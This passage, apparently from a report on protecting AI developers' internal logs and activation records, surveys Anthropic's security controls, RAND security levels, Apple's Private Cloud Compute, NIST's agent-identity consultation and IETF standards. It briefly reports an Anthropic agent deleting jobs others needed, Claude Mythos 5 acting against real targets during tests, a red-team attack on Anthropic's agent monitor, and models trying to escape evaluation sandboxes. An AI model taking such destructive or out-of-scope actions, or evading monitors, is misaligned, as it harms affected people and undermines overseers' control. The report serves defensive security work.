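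GitGuardian sells software that finds and tracks leaked secrets, so it benefits when companies worry about them. In its press release (GitGuardian, 2026), the chief executive promotes the company's tools. The count may still be right, but it may have risen because programmers published more code or because GitGuardian got better at recognizing secrets. GitGuardian also found that code written with AI assistants leaked secrets twice as often, but the assistants may not be the cause, since people who use them may work on different projects or have less experience.

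GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes retests of secrets that the company had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later. Owners had revoked only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets during that year. At this rate, half of those that worked in January 2026 would still work about eight years later.

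GitGuardian (2026) also gives figures for secrets found in later years:

| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Most owners who cancel a leaked secret seem to do it early. After that, the share of leaked secrets that still work falls slowly, perhaps because the remaining owners don't know about the leak or fear that replacing the secret will break a working system, which is the reason GitGuardian gives. Automatic expiry would solve much of this.

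The percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian can test. The company says about 46% of critical secrets come from services with no way to check whether they still work, and the owners of those secrets may behave differently. A valid secret is also not always dangerous, because some open only test accounts or data that is already public. For an AI developer, the figures are mainly a reason not to rely on people to find and cancel old keys by hand.

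### Cases that nobody has disclosed

These incidents are public because someone noticed them and an organization, a customer or a journalist chose to report them. They can't show how often credentials are stolen, or whether Anthropic and METR have more problems than their competitors or just disclose more. The Next Web found no comparable reports from Anthropic's rivals about failures in their own safeguards.

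The disclosures are also incomplete. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version of its Risk Report. A Claude model that reviewed the draft at Anthropic's request rated that incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. METR showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording.

How the incidents were discovered probably biases the sample further. The thief in the METR incident used an enormous amount of computing, and Anthropic's agent deleted jobs that other people needed. A tip revealed the contractors' access, and a researcher reported the fault in the transcript viewer. Someone who copied a few hours of activation records would not run up a bill or delete anything, so the theft might never be discovered.

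Most of the known thefts were of API keys that let people run a model. None of the accounts describes a theft of activation records or an intruder using a maintenance interface to alter a live model. Such attacks might be rare, or developers might not have detected or disclosed them.

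## What do AI developers and standards bodies do today?

AI developers have published more about how they protect model weights than about who may read their internal logs. Anthropic has described hardware keys for staff, approval by a second employee and signatures on its models' text, but its published lists of controls include no rule for activation records. Standards bodies have finished many of the parts an activation gateway would need, but most of their work on AI agents is still in draft or under consultation.

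### Anthropic's controls on model weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect the weights of its more capable models. Staff log in with hardware keys that work only on the genuine site, and only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. A second employee must approve access to weights and "other sensitive resources", a phrase that could include activation records.

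The other five controls block unapproved software on staff devices, keep weights out of external storage, separate sensitive networks from the rest, monitor for unusual activity, and limit how fast data can leave.

Some of these measures would do little to protect logs. With a speed limit of 10 megabytes a second, two terabytes of weights would take more than two days to copy out, which would give a security team time to notice. The two gigabytes of activations from a 1,000-token text would take just over three minutes, and the transcript would take almost no time. The network rule stops a thief who tries a stolen credential from home, but not an AI instance that finds someone else's token while running inside the approved network.

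Anthropic designed these protections against criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. They are not meant to stop the most capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so the protections are not designed to stop an engineer who can request an hour on such a system, or presumably an agent that works with that engineer's permissions.

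According to rud.is, Anthropic listed the same ten controls in August 2026 but redacted caveats on six of them. Anthropic didn't identify the six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known exceptions. It also said that no leading AI developer can currently stop the attackers Anthropic excludes.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known yardstick for such claims comes from RAND, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

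| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 experts, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

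RAND judged that no developer could reach SL5 at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from governments. The stated scope of Anthropic's program includes the criminal groups in SL3 but not all of the insiders, so the company probably should not be credited with meeting the whole level.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used the same scale, recommending SL2 for models that reach some dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) instead limits people's access according to risk, allowing a core research team to use a high-risk model but only a small number of experts to use a critical-risk one.

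OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a mechanism closer to the gateway in this report's example. An internal service called AccessManager sends access requests to approvers chosen by policy. Access to storage that contains model weights needs more than one approver, and permissions for sensitive resources expire. A developer could use the same kind of service to protect activation records, though OpenAI's main example is weights.

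These documents are one to two years old, and all three companies may have changed their systems since. The documents are also weak evidence about logs, because RAND's levels measure protection against the theft of weights. A developer could reach SL4 and still let every employee read every transcript.

### Customer data and internal logs

Anthropic has published less about its other records:

| Material | Controls that Anthropic has described |
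|---|---|
| Model weights | The ten controls, and fewer accounts with standing access |
| Customer data | Fewer accounts with standing access |
| Transcripts of internal work | Automated monitoring, with a central record planned for January 2027 |
| Activation records | None specific to them |

Anthropic has not quantified its reduction in standing access. As part of the same security effort, which began in April 2026, it required its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. An activation gateway would need the same check, but Anthropic did not name the method. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which would limit what a prompt injection could send outside. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, which suggests that such changes take considerable effort at a company that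 has grown quickly.

Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default given customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, rud.is reports. For the newer Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases some of the text written between tool calls. This is meant to make it harder for competitors to train on the text, but Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

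Anthropic also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had asked it to keep none. It argues mainly that some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. It has seen intruders use a stolen account or API key to attack the customer who owned it, and it caught several of them only by comparing many requests. Longer retention therefore makes stolen credentials easier to detect, but it also leaves more private text for a thief to find.

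Privacy can also be a reason not to monitor. In February 2026, a small minority of Anthropic employees had opted out of having their coding agents monitored, some because they worked with user data that the monitor could not yet protect well enough. People with security clearances use Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on government-approved networks. Anthropic did not monitor that use either, and did not itself have access to the logs.

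One published restriction on models' access appears in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview worked widely inside the company as an autonomous agent but had no permission to manage access controls. Staff did occasionally give the model "relatively sensitive internal access", and Anthropic acknowledged that this increased the risk of exposing data.

### Signed text and a central record

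In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic, the text that its models read and write. The signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault. Of the measures Anthropic describes as fully in use, signing is the closest to a signed access request, but it protects the text rather than controlling who may read it. The roadmap does not explain who holds the signing keys or whether each AI instance has its own.

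Signing grew out of a larger project to verify which model produced an answer. Anthropic has a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. If the prototype proves reliable, it could detect the kind of model swap that Nguyen and Husain simulated.

By January 2027, the company also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs of attackers or misbehaving insiders, both human and AI. These records would make it much easier to find out who opened run 311's activations, but they would also be a very attractive target. The AI that searches them would need to read some of the company's most sensitive material, including text that an attacker may have written to mislead it. It should therefore be able to raise an alert but not edit the records.

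### What outside evaluators receive

So far, evaluators have mostly had access to models, documents and conversations with staff. For a risk report on its models, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. This is useful because an evaluator who sees only the public version can't judge whether a company has hidden something important.

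A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. According to rud.is, Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public August report to keep them out of search engines and training data. An evaluator's notes can therefore be as useful to an attacker as the logs, and evaluators can expose such material by accident, as METR's faulty transcript viewer showed.

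Developers can also lack access to logs that outside testers hold. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real targets during the Institute's tests, and the Institute had the transcripts. Anthropic had not yet reviewed them when it published its August report, so it had to assess a serious incident involving its own model without the main evidence.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of conditions. Tests should run without internet access by default. Evaluators should check this before each evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and stop any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. These conditions protect outsiders from the model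 but don't cover how an evaluator would log in to Anthropic's own records.

That will matter more once the promised embedded evaluators start work inside the company. Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal on the evaluators' funding, access and independence by December 15, 2026. The roadmap does not specify what credentials they would use.

The type of account that embedded evaluators use affects their independence. If they use ordinary staff accounts, the company can end their access at any moment, and its logs may not distinguish them from employees. Separate credentials with a fixed term would be better, as long as the company records every early cancellation and the reason for it where the evaluators can see them. Embedded evaluators should also not be able to alter the systems they assess, because if they could, they would share responsibility for the results.

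Outside review is not automatic even where the rules provide for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

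### Apple's servers without a debugging interface

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. Apple left the means of inspecting a running server out of the software instead of deciding which engineers may use them. The servers have no interactive debugger and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to run commands on a distant machine. The only logs and measurements that can leave a server are those Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. The server deletes the customer's data after answering the request.

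Apple also tries to make this checkable by publishing the server software and recording each version in a public log. Before a customer's device sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in that log. If Apple secretly installed a version with a debugging tool on a server, customers' devices should refuse to send requests to that server, though customers still have to trust Apple's hardware.

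This removes several problems that a gateway has to manage. Because the interface doesn't exist, no one can steal a credential for it, and a tired engineer can't approve a bad request to use it. If a court or a senior manager ordered the interface opened, staff would first have to publish new software.

Engineers working on these servers cannot look at the request that caused a failure. They have to reproduce the fault with test data, which may be impossible if the fault depends on something unusual in a customer's text. If they need a measurement that nobody planned for, they must write, review and publish a new version of the software and then wait for the fault to happen again. Researchers who need activations from real conversations could not use these servers at all, and neither could a developer that wants to search transcripts for misuse, as Anthropic does.

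Predefined logs could still replace some access to raw activations. In the example, instance 4,172 found that values in one layer of the network grew abnormally before run 311 failed. A log of the largest value in each of 100 layers, recorded once a minute, would have shown the same growth, and the agent might never have needed the full records. Six hours of this log would contain 36,000 numbers, about 72 kilobytes, and would reveal very little of the underlying text. But predefined logs work only for faults that someone has anticipated, and training runs of new models often fail in unexpected ways.

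Apple's approach therefore suits a finished model that handles private data better than it suits a research cluster. A developer could use both approaches, with no debugging interface on the servers that answer customers and a gateway for training runs. Anthropic has been testing a related restriction. It built prototype environments cut off from other networks and ran workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, though it gave no figures for the loss of productivity.

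### NIST's consultation

The US government's main effort on agent identity is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with companies to show how they can apply security standards. In February 2026, the center published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), a concept paper that proposed applying existing identity standards to AI agents. NIST asked for comments by April 2 on how organizations use agents and which standards they follow, and on how to identify agents, limit their permissions, audit their actions and reduce prompt injection. It also asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries.

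NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the project, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session about it. One response, from the digital identity software company Spruce Systems (2026), proposes giving the identity and the means of proving it to the environment in which the agent runs, along with that environment's storage, computing power and network access. This is practical because companies already manage software containers in a similar way. It would work well for instance 4,172 if each task had its own environment, but if five agents shared an environment, they would also share an identity.

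In its article on the comments, NIST reports that specialists have not yet settled on a preferred way to deploy agents. Many of them expect cloud services to offer better protection because they can use hardware roots of trust, but people will keep running agents on their own computers. A rule that tied every agent to security hardware might therefore be much harder to follow on a laptop than in a data centre. An AI developer could adopt such a rule for its own training clusters without waiting for others.

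The project has not yet produced a finished guideline. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still describes the project as "potential" and refers to a draft description to come. Most of the page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". The center has used a new resource hub to publish a summary of the comments, and it will release material and accept feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. The planned demonstration could be valuable because most of the agent identity systems described so far have run only in small tests or simulations.

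### Adopted standards, drafts and proposals

Many of the relevant technical standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit a draft to it, and an individual draft has no official standing. A working group may adopt a draft and revise it, often for years, before the IETF approves it as a standard. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Companies sometimes advertise support for a draft as if it were a standard, so it is worth checking which stage a document has reached:

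| Text | Status | Use for an activation gateway |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Adopted IETF standard | Gives a program limited access on someone's behalf |
| DPoP | Adopted IETF standard | Ties an access token to a private key |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Adopted IETF standard | Names the exact run, hours and operation |
| SPIFFE | Open specification in wide use | Gives each program an identity and a short-lived certificate |
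| WIMSE | IETF working group drafts | Carries program identities between different systems |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF working group draft | Carries the origin of a request through a chain of services |
| Agent authenticators from the FIDO Alliance | Early work | Would tie an agent's key to a user's identity |
| Drake's agent registry | Individual draft | Would tie each agent to a physical device |
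| NIST's guidance on protecting tokens (IR 8587) | Draft | Advises organizations on keeping tokens safe |

The adopted standards cover the simplest version of the example. The engineer logs in, the agent's runtime gets a certificate, and the gateway issues a token for six hours of run 311 that works only with the agent's key. A developer could build this today without new cryptography, but would have to write its own rules for what counts as an instance, because none of these standards defines one.

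The gaps appear when a request passes through several systems. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is meant for programs that need to recognise one another across clouds or companies. NIST describes it as an emerging standard that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth. It would matter to an AI developer that rented computers from several providers, because run 311 might be stored with one provider while the agent works at another.

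Transaction Tokens cover requests between services behind the gateway. Suppose the gateway queries an index for the location of the records, and the index sends a storage service a request to open them. Normally, the storage service may be able to identify only the index as the sender. A Transaction Token is a short-lived signed statement that travels with the request, so the storage service can also check that the request began with instance 4,172 and engineer 86's mandate. It could then refuse to open run 298 if a fault caused the index to request that run by mistake. NIST notes that the aim is to narrow permissions as one service or agent passes work to another.

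The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that would remain linked to the user, so that a service could tell the agent from the person. NIST says this work is in its early phases. Ganesan's proposal has a similar aim but is not a FIDO specification. Without a common specification, an AI developer can still give its agents hardware-held keys for its own gateway, because it controls both the agents and the gateway. An outside service would have to support each developer's system separately before it could rely on such keys.
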